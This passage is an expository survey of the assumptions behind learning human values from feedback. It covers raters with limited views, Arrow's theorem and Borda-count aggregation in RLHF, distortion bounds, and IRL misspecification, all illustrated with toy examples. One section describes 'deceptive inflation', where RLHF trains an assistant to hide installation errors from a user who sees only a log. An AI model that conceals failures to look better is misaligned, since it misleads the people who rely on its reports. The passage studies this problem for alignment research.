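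These experiments show that designers can make an assumption truer. The groups were small, though, and the tests compared individual answers. Each person gave up to fifty, so a few unusual people could have influenced the results. The method also has a problem when nobody knows the true rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences, not what they want. In the delivery game, people had been told what to want. A developer who trains raters to judge medical advice has to assume that the training doesn't change their values, and the raters' later answers can't confirm that assumption.

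### Judges who see only part of the outcome

A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly can still reward the wrong behaviour if she doesn't know what happened. Lang and colleagues study a rater who sees only some of the evidence, forms a belief about the rest, and applies the formula to the reward she expects. The learning system assumes she saw everything, so it learns how good an outcome looks to her and trains the AI system to produce outcomes that look good.

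In one example, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log, and the assistant can hide error messages. Suppose that when the log is empty, the user, Ana, believes there is a 20% chance that the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried to install anything.

| What happened | True value to Ana | What the log contains | How good it looks to her |
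|---|---|---|---|
| The program works | 6 | A success message | 6 |
| The installation failed, with errors visible | −2 | An error message | −2 |
| The installation failed, with errors hidden | −3 | Nothing | 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6 |
| The assistant did not try | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |

If half of all installations succeed, leaving errors visible is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = 2 on average. Hiding them is worth only 1.5, but to Ana it looks worth 2.7, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors. If she instead thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time, it would look worse to her than an error message, and RLHF would not train the assistant to hide errors.

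Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better than an honest one because the judge overestimates it more. A suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the assistant performs worse by the judge's own preferences to avoid being underestimated. For example, it may fill the log with pages of detail that Ana would prefer not to read, because she would assume from a short log that it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

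Knowing exactly what Ana believes would help, but it may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose that when she sees this message, she thinks there is a 90% chance that errors would have been visible and a 10% chance that they would have been hidden. Her ratings then determine only the weighted average of the rewards for these two cases. If that average is 6, the reward could be 6 in both cases. It could also be 5 when errors are visible and 15 when they are hidden, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. A system that learned the second pair of rewards would hide errors, even with a perfect model of Ana's beliefs.

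In general, two accounts of the judge's values fit the same comparisons if the difference between them has the same average under every belief she might form. Here the differences are −1 and 9, so their average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. As with the planner-reward pairs that fit Ben's behaviour, more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two accounts.

Lang and colleagues also tested the correction on simulated judges in four small installation problems. A system that ignored the judge's limited view never learned the best behaviour, while one that modelled her beliefs learned it in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the ambiguity would remain. They prove that when a judge's beliefs leave no ambiguity, small errors in describing those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

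### What must the system know about the judge's beliefs?

A belief in this theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events, which is far more than anyone has in mind when reading a log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use something more realistic, a list of features that the judge cares about. Her rating of an observation o is

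rating(o) = Σ bᵢ(o) wᵢ,

where bᵢ(o) is how much of feature i she believes is present and wᵢ is how much she values it. The true value of what happened uses the same weights but the amounts that were really present.

In a 2017 experiment, raters watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so the raters approved. Suppose a judge rates such a video at 5 because she believes the hand has grasped the ball. A system that has information about her belief can attribute the rating to grasping and teach the robot to grasp. Without that information, it would attribute the rating to holding a hand in front of a ball.

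Now suppose she rates a second video at −3 because she believes that the hand grasped the ball and broke a vase. Breaking a vase must then be worth −8 to her. If she never believed in any video that a vase had broken, her ratings would contain no information about vases, and the robot might break them freely. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs are varied enough, meaning that every combination of features that could occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed occurred.

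This restores identification, but only under strong assumptions. The system must be given the features the judge cares about, how much of each is present in every possible course of events, and how much of each she believes is present in everything she might see, which leaves only the weights to learn. Her ratings can't supply the rest, because if she approves of the hand in front of the ball, she may mistakenly believe it was grasping the ball, or she may simply like hands in front of balls. The researchers could show her the scene from a second angle and see whether she changes her mind, but they would have to assume that she interprets the new view correctly.

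Lang and Forré accept that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use. They prove that a substitute model is sufficient if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the judge's beliefs are varied enough to determine the values in the substitute too. A richer model is more likely to meet the first condition, but it has more unknowns to determine. They suggest building a substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, which they present as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

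### Arrow's theorem

So far there has been only one judge. Now suppose there are three. Ben prefers cake to soup and soup to salad, Ana prefers soup to salad and salad to cake, and Carla prefers salad to cake and cake to soup. By two votes to one, the group prefers cake to soup, soup to salad, and salad to cake. No reward function can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to give cake a higher number than soup, soup a higher number than salad, and salad a higher number than cake.

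The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into a ranking for the group. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. It works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, with no cycles.
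3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

A reward function automatically satisfies the second condition, because its outputs are numbers, which have an order. If developers treat raters' comparisons only as votes and learn one reward function from them, their method must break at least one of the other four conditions.

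### Pooled comparisons as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that RLHF implicitly uses a voting rule. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen evenly, and a reward function that can give any number to any option.

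Suppose three raters prefer cake to soup and soup to salad, while two prefer soup to salad and salad to cake.

| | Cake | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who prefer it to cake | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share who prefer it to soup | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share who prefer it to salad | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted reward, with salad at 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Soup gets the highest reward, although three of the five raters prefer cake. If the developers leave out salad and ask only about soup and cake, cake gets the higher reward, by 0.41. No rater has changed their mind about cake or soup, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's fourth condition. The developers can therefore change which answer wins by choosing which other answers to include in the comparison.

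Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, if the three who like cake pretend to prefer salad to soup, soup's average falls to 40% and salad's rises to 50%, so cake wins with 60%.

A Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students about college, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10. Including it then adds an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user. If the 20% gained only 2 units, including it would lower the average by 0.4 units. If people always choose the option they prefer,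 80% choose to leave the information out in both cases, so the comparisons are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can work out from such data which option has the higher average value.

The votes don't have to come from different people. Anthropic published a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number, and judged answers by the bottom of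 that range. Their best version preferred the harmful answer in 13% of cases and was about as accurate on helpfulness as the ordinary model trained on both, at 66% against 68%. The method didn't require a record of which instructions the raters had followed, but the designers had to decide that when judgements conflict, the worst one should count.

### When everyone agrees and still loses

At least the Borda count respects unanimous preferences. Restricting the possible reward functions can remove even that guarantee, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They study *linear* rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, and prove that fitting them with the Bradley-Terry model can break two rules:

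- *Pareto optimality*, which is Arrow's third condition: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some permitted reward function agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the learned one should too.

Two features, length and politeness, are enough to illustrate the proof's construction. A majority of raters value both equally, while the rest dislike length and don't care about politeness.

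| Answer | Length | Politeness | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The groups disagree about every pair among A, B and C, and the majority is the same size each time. The best fit therefore puts equal gaps between the three rewards. A weighted sum can do this only if length has a positive weight and politeness has a weight of zero. If we add near-copies of A, B and C, the weights hardly change. The near-copy of C, called D, is slightly shorter and slightly more polite. Everyone prefers D to C, but D gets the lower reward because it is shorter.

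More flexible reward functions don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that the learned reward can still contradict unanimous preferences when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. They explain that when raters disagree, large differences in reward increase the loss. This limits the reward differences the fit can assign, and it prioritises the most common and largest differences between answers. For linear rewards, changing the data can restore Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size, but majority consistency can still fail.

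This matters less with thousands of raters, because they are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the theory to systems trained on a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. In such a system, the failure would mean rewarding an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than its rival. Ge and colleagues offer a different rule that satisfies both conditions for linear rewards. It is based on how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote, and it never overrides a unanimous preference. Developers would have to replace their usual fitting procedure to use it.

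### How much value can pooling lose?

Satisfying conditions like these doesn't guarantee that people end up with answers they value. To measure how much value a method can lose, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define its *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any policy could give users to the average value that the method's policy gives them. They assume that users value answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and all choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β.

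Suppose β is 5. For 20% of users, one special answer has a value of 1 and every other answer has a value of 0. For the remaining 80%, the special answer has a value of 0 and every other answer has a value of 0.1. The first group picks the special answer 99% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time, so it wins about 50% of its comparisons overall. The other answers also tie with one another. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses and don't show which answer is special. But the special answer has an average value of 0.2 and the others each have an average value of 0.08, so a method that picks one of the others gives users 40% of the average value they could have had.

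The strong preference of the minority gets lost because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. A preference ten times stronger moves the choice rate only about four times as far from 50%. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 when β is 5.

Some methods do much worse than this limit. If nothing restricts how far the language model can move from its earlier behaviour, the distortion of RLHF is above the limit but no more than its square, which is 6.4 here. Developers usually do restrict this, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β, or has no upper bound if the pairs for comparison come from an unfavourable distribution. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't fit a reward function, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted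 mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion exactly matches the limit.

These figures describe the worst populations that the theorems allow, so they don't show how much value real chatbots lose. They are good evidence that the choice of method matters and that even unlimited data from a diverse population can leave out something important.

### Are strengths of preference comparable?

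In this model, many comparisons from each person would solve the problem. Someone who chooses cake over soup 95% of the time must care more about the difference than someone who does so 60% of the time. The system could estimate everyone's values and choose the option with the highest average value.

If we knew how much Ben, Ana and Carla value each lunch on a common scale, a rule that used those values would also escape Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rules based on rankings alone.

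| | Cake | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ana | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Carla | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| Total with Ana's values doubled | 19 | 28 | 12 |

Their rankings produced a cycle, but the totals put cake first, soup second and salad third. Adding up people's values works for any set of values, can't produce cycles, preserves unanimous preferences and gives nobody the power to dictate the result. The comparison between cake and soup depends only on how much people value those two, so adding salad to the menu can't reverse it.

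Escaping Arrow's conclusion requires that a unit of value for Ana is worth the same as a unit for Ben. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the conclusion still holds with numbers instead of rankings if each person's numbers have their own unit and zero point, with no way to convert between them.

Choices can't determine the conversion, because doubling Ana's values and halving her β leaves all her choice probabilities the same. But doubling her values changes the best lunch for the group from cake to soup. Ana may care more than her choices suggest and choose more carelessly, and no record of the three friends' choices could show whether this is so.

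Gölz and colleagues avoid the question by giving everyone the same β, which assumes that people who waver equally often care equally much. The table uses another common convention, in which each person's favourite gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. This implies that nobody has more at stake than anyone else, which is wrong if Ana is allergic to cake.

Other evidence has the same problem. If Ana would pay £6 for soup instead of cake and Ben would pay £3 for the reverse, she may care twice as much, or a pound may matter twice as much to him. A friend who knows them both could judge who would be more disappointed, and most people would trust that judgement when an allergy is involved. But the judgement is about how much each person's wishes should count, so a system that relies on it makes a normative assumption.

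### Would comparable values settle everything?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) was not very worried about Arrow's theorem, partly because AI systems might be able to compare people's preferences. He was more concerned about impossibility theorems that hold even when everyone's welfare is known and comparable. These apply when a decision affects who will exist, as a system's allocation of medical resources might.

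He takes the simplest of them from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Suppose lives at welfare 100 are excellent and lives at welfare 1 to 3 are barely worth living. The theorem combines four principles that many people accept:

1. Some population at 100 is at least as good as any population at 3, however large.
2. Raising that population to 101 and adding people at 1 does not make things worse.
3. If enough people at 1 are added, an equal population of the same total size, with everyone at 2, is at least as good as the unequal one.
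4. The same number of people at 3 is better still.

The last three steps together imply that a huge population at 3 is better than the excellent population, which contradicts the first principle. So no function that ranks every population can satisfy all four principles.

Eckersley argues that learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the impossibility result. If people accept all four principles, their pairwise judgements will contain the same cycle, and a system that outputs a complete ranking has to overrule some of those judgements. He proposes that the system should instead sometimes treat two outcomes as impossible to rank. It has to do this for at least two of the comparisons in a cycle. In the lunch example, if the system is sure that cake is better than soup and soup is better than salad, then cake must be better than salad, so the system can't be uncertain only about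 cake and salad.

The system still needs a rule for what to do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better option, and treating the uncertain options as equal, but says none is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, favours people who are content with how things are, and asking a human makes the outcome depend on which human is asked.

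## How much harm does a wrong assumption do?

The methods described so far work if their assumptions about people are true, but hardly anyone believes those assumptions are exactly true. A strong assumption lets a system rule out more explanations of the same behaviour. If the assumption is false, the system may rule out the right explanation, and more data then make it more confident of a wrong one. A weaker assumption is less likely to exclude the truth, but it leaves the system less certain even when the assumption is true.

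### A repeated mistake read as a wish

Suppose Ben wants salad but can't resist cake, and buys cake every day. A system assumes that he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5, and that the food he wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth −1. Under these assumptions, someone who wants cake buys cake on 73% of days, and someone who wants salad buys cake on 27%. Each cake purchase therefore multiplies the system's odds that Ben wants cake by 73/27, or about 2.7.

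A second system makes the same calculation but allows a 10% chance that temptation alone decides what Ben buys, in which case he would take cake on 73% of days regardless of what he wants. Both systems start at even odds.

| Days of cake | Odds that Ben wants cake, Boltzmann only | Odds with a 10% chance of temptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 9.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
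| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After ten days, the first system stocks cake and calculates an expected regret of about 0.0001 a day, but the actual regret is 2. The second system also stocks cake, but other evidence could still change its choice. If Ben makes a remark that is 100 times as likely to come from someone who wants salad as from someone who wants cake, the second system's odds become 10 to 1 in favour of salad, while the first system's are still 220 to 1 in favour of cake. The drawback of this caution is that if Ben really does love cake, his purchases can never raise the second system's odds in favour of cake above 10 to 1.

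Letting the first system estimate β from the purchases would not help, because someone who gives in to temptation every day makes the same purchases as someone who clearly prefers cake and chooses with very little noise.

### What models of people leave out

In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a model can miss besides weakness of will: what the person could do, what they knew, and what they were planning.

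Their simplest example is someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action can require an assumption. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, software that labels the blow as a chosen action relies on an assumption about how reflexes relate to values.

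Plans make values harder to infer because the reward may come long after the effort. Internet companies have records of people reading course notes night after night, but much less often have records of the exam and the job that followed. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they simply enjoy boring work predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes the plan could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong for some minor reason, it scores 98. A developer who compares the models by accuracy will choose the first, even though it is wrong about why the person works and predicts that they would ignore a shortcut to the goal.

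Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The reward shrank slightly with each day of waiting, so a rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. The simulated person put it off until the last possible day. After six days, a model that assumed optimal behaviour plus random noise assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of the reward returned almost to where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

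Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) that being wrong about a person's *choice set*, the list of options the person had, can be catastrophic in some cases. Suppose the shop runs out of salad every morning before Ben arrives, but the system believes he could have had some. Each purchase still multiplies the system's odds that he wants cake by 2.7, although he had no choice and his purchases contain no information about his tastes. The opposite mistake does less damage here. If the system believes there was only cake when there was also salad, it learns nothing from the purchase and keeps its prior.

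### Which errors are harmless?

These examples show that some errors matter, but not which ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general answer. Suppose the system assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour by a rule f, when they actually do it by a rule g. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward function R′ that satisfies

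f(R′) = g(R),

where R is the true reward function. The assumed rule is *robust* to the error if R′ is always close enough to R. The 2022 paper considers two standards of closeness. Under the first, R′ and R must have the same best policies. Under the second, which is stricter, they must rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policy correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
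|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, provided the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Optimality | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy, in which people gain a bonus for varying their choices | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong size of bonus |

As the first row shows, a system can assume the Boltzmann formula and still find what is best for people who don't follow it. Suppose Ana has three routes home, which take 30, 35 and 60 minutes, and only wants to save time. She takes the first on 50% of days, the second on 10% because she usually forgets it exists, and the third on 40%. No value of β fits these figures if only time matters, but the system still learns that the 30-minute route is best. However, it ranks the other two in the wrong order. If the 30-minute route closes, it will recommend the 60-minute route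 over the 35-minute one, for a regret of 25 minutes.

Ben doesn't meet the condition in the first row, because he takes the worse option most often.

If data are unlimited and rewards can be any size, as the theorem assumes, a wrong β is harmless even by the stricter standard, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Ghosal and colleagues, however, found that overestimating β did damage. With few observations and a short list of candidate reward functions, a system can't shrink the rewards to compensate, so it treats each mistake as stronger evidence of the person's preferences than it is.

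None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead from one state to another. But this result requires the best policies to match exactly, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward function. Checking this required a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

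The numerical difference between the inferred rewards and the true ones is not a good measure of harm. If Ben prefers salad to cake by a millionth of a point and the system infers the reverse, the two sets of rewards are almost identical, but they rank his lunches in opposite orders. Multiplying his true rewards by a thousand makes the difference large without changing the ranking.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead use a measure that Skalse and other colleagues introduced in *STARC* (2023). It has three steps:

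1. Take all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Keep the smallest of them.
2. Divide it by its length, so that only the proportions between the rewards matter.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the distance between the two results.

For a single choice of lunch, the first step just subtracts the average. Suppose salad is worth 3 to Ben, soup 2 and cake 1. Subtracting the average gives 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by the length gives about 0.71, 0 and −0.71.

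| What the system infers | Salad | Soup | Cake | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right values, ten times too large | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Soup slightly overrated | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Salad and soup swapped | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben doesn't care | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Everything reversed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The distance bounds the worst regret that can result from moving to a policy that the inferred rewards favour, where regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It bounds this regret from both above and below, up to constant factors, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee low regret.

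### How a small error can become a large one

Using this measure, Skalse and Abate call a model robust to within ε if the reward function it infers is never further than ε from the true one. They also require the model to stay within ε when its assumptions are correct, and to be able to account for any behaviour the person might produce. They then show that even tiny errors in a model's assumptions can be serious.

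The first result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose Ben chooses salad on 50.1% of days, but the system records 49.9%. A Boltzmann system will infer the opposite preference, at a distance of 1 from his true one. The theorem shows that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the error in the behaviour. A rule that excludes people who hardly care about anything does not help if it only sets a minimum size for the rewards, because shaping can make rewards large without affecting any choice.

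This result doesn't necessarily mean serious harm, because the distance measures regret as a share of what is at stake. If Ben is nearly indifferent, even a complete reversal does him almost no harm. But without β, a system can't determine how much he cares.

The second result shows that assuming the wrong discount factor can do a lot of harm. If the assumed value is wrong by any amount, no model that is insensitive to shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

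Ana's two roads home show how this happens. Her true rewards were −12 for the left turn, −20 for the lake road it leads to, −5 for the right turn and −10 for the ring road. Her discount factor is 0.9, so going right is worth 16 more to her than going left. Suppose the system knows the rewards for the right turn and the ring road but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. Going right then seems to be worth −5 − 0.89 × 10 = −13.9. To explain her choices, it has to make going left worth −29.9:

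(left turn) + 0.89 × (lake road) = −29.9.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation. The system could infer −12.1 for the turn and −20 for the lake road, which is almost exactly right. It could also infer −1,809.9 for the turn and +2,000 for the lake road, which would mean that Ana hates the turn but loves the road it leads to. Suppose the system then plans her route with the correct discount factor, perhaps because somebody has since measured it. With the second pair, it values going left at −1,809.9 + 0.9 × 2,000 = −9.9, which is higher than the −14 for going right. It therefore sends her left, which is the wrong way, for a regret of 16 on every trip.

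If the system had also planned with 0.89, the error would have cancelled out on these roads, and the system would have recommended the turn Ana takes most often. The danger arises when a system plans with different assumptions from those it used to learn, for example because it treats some of her impatience as a mistake.

The third result is the same as the second, except that it concerns errors about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a grid that may be slippery. On slippery ground, a step right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Other steps scatter in the same way. Here is one pair of reward functions that fits their description.

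| Where the step ends | Likes moving right | Likes rightward diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Average for stepping right on slippery ground | 1 | (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 |

Both people step right on slippery ground, and the averages for every other step are also the same for both. On firm ground, where each step goes where they aim it, the first should go right and the second should go left. If the second person is walking on ice and the system assumes the ground is firm, it will infer that they like going directly right. When the ice melts, a helper acting on this inference will take them right, and they will get −1 per step instead of the +1 they could have had.

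Skalse and Abate describe their results as a serious challenge to learning what people want through IRL. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems. For instance, if a person gains reward from only one kind of step, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. The restriction helps only if it is true of the person.

### When a better model gives better answers

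*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a more accurate model of human behaviour makes the inferred rewards correspondingly more accurate. The paper describes the reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and measures the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. It measures the error in the human model by the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real behaviour. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its probability in the model, so it is zero for a perfect model.

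The first result is pessimistic. For any set of observations and any assumed model in which actions can vary continuously, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, but whose true θ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 get more from high numbers, and people with θ near 0 get more from low ones. The system sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is near 1. But people with θ near 0 might greatly overrate numbers in an interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that their behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the model, but it contains the only choice the system saw, so the inference could be wrong.

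Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the system happens to observe. Their second result rules out such cases and gives a bound:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The bound requires the data to single out one θ. It also requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be *strongly concave* in θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again as θ rises further. This usually seems natural, since raising the value of chocolate shouldn't make anyone switch to vanilla, but it fails in a simple maze that Hong and colleagues found. In that maze, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

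If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in θ. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

They also bound the divergence itself for two biases, false beliefs about the results of actions and short-sightedness. For short-sightedness, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)],

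where γ is the assumed discount factor and γ′ is the person's own. With four actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to about 7.3. That is far too large to be useful, since a divergence of 0.01 is already enough for a noticeable error. The formula does show that the divergence disappears as the two discount factors approach each other.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

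The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. Hong and colleagues first simulated people in three small grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and squares of lava to avoid. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The system had to infer only the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small departures from the assumed model caused small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than in proportion to the departures.

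They found the same pattern in a version of the Lunar Lander game, where the system had to infer the position of the landing pad. Here the simulated players misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

They then recorded ten real people playing. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained an artificial player to imitate the recordings, and gradually changed the system's model from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model came closer to the real players, and there was no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

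This is useful evidence, but the tests were fairly easy. The system had to infer a single number each time, so there was little room for one wrong reward to compensate for another. The researchers also knew where the pad was, so they could calibrate the model, which is much harder for Ben's lunch.

Simulations by Chan and colleagues are less reassuring: treating a bias as noise affected the inferences far more than which bias a person had.

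### Why both sets of theorems can be right

Skalse and Abate conclude that value learning is very sensitive to small errors, while Hong and colleagues are optimistic. Their theorems do not contradict each other because they allow different reward functions and measure different things.

| | Skalse and Abate (2024) | Hong and colleagues, the optimistic result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Any, for the results on discounting and environments | Those described by θ, with only one that fits best |
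| Measure of error | How differently the rewards rank policies | Squared distance between values of θ |
| Cases covered | The worst | The average over datasets |
| Extra condition on people | None | Strongly concave log-probabilities |

The most important difference is in the first row. The example of Ana's lake road shows what happens when we change only that row. In the middle column below, the designers already know that the lake road is worth −20, so only the value of the left turn is unknown. In the last column, they know neither value.

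| Assumed discount factor (the true one is 0.9) | Inferred left turn, if the lake road is known | Value of the lake road above which the system sends Ana the wrong way, if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | −12.1 | 1,590 |
| 0.8 | −13 | 150 |
| 0.5 | −16 | 30 |

With one unknown, the error in the left turn is exactly ten times the error in the discount factor, the kind of proportional relation Hong and colleagues hoped for. With two unknowns, an error of any size can send Ana the wrong way, as Skalse and Abate found. But the smaller the error in the discount factor, the more extreme the lake road's value has to be for this to happen. Nobody who knows Ana would believe that a 20-minute road gives her pleasure worth 1,590 minutes. A system with a sensible prior over the size of rewards would therefore be fairly safe with a discount factor of 0.89, but not with 0.5, where a value of 31 is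 enough to send her the wrong way.

That prior is another hardcoded assumption, and we can't test it by observing her trips. Assuming that the lake road is worth −20 serves the same purpose better, if that value is correct.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique reward function, which most real problems do not have, and for leaving it unclear how often the concavity condition holds. They also object that the distance between values of θ need not correspond to any difference in what people should do. These criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues had already listed all three as limitations.

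Even when the theorem's conditions hold, its bound guarantees little if the model is badly wrong. Suppose β is 1 and the system has to infer how much more cake is worth to Ben than salad, on a scale from −1 to 1. The true figure is −1, but temptation makes Ben choose as if it were 2 higher, so he buys cake on 73% of days. A Boltzmann system that doesn't model temptation infers +1. The squared error is 4, the largest possible on this scale. The divergence between the model and Ben is 0.46 and c is about 0.045, so the bound is about 20, which allows even this error.

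### Would a bad fit give the error away?

A false model of how a person chooses will often still predict their behaviour well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, from 2025, explains why. If a person takes every available action at least occasionally, some reward function makes a Boltzmann-type model reproduce their behaviour exactly. The method will therefore return a definite reward function even for someone who doesn't choose in that way, and that function may not be the person's actual one.

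The paper distinguishes this from statistical error, which arises when a system has too little data or uses a method that can't represent the patterns in the data. The paper's guarantees bound only statistical error.

If the designers restrict which rewards a system can consider, the system can fail to fit a person's behavior, which gives the designers a chance to notice that something is wrong. In the example of Ana's three routes, a system that assumed she cared only about travel time could not explain why she took the 60-minute route four times as often as the 35-minute one. But the designers would still have to decide whether she likes something about the longer route or has forgotten the shorter one.

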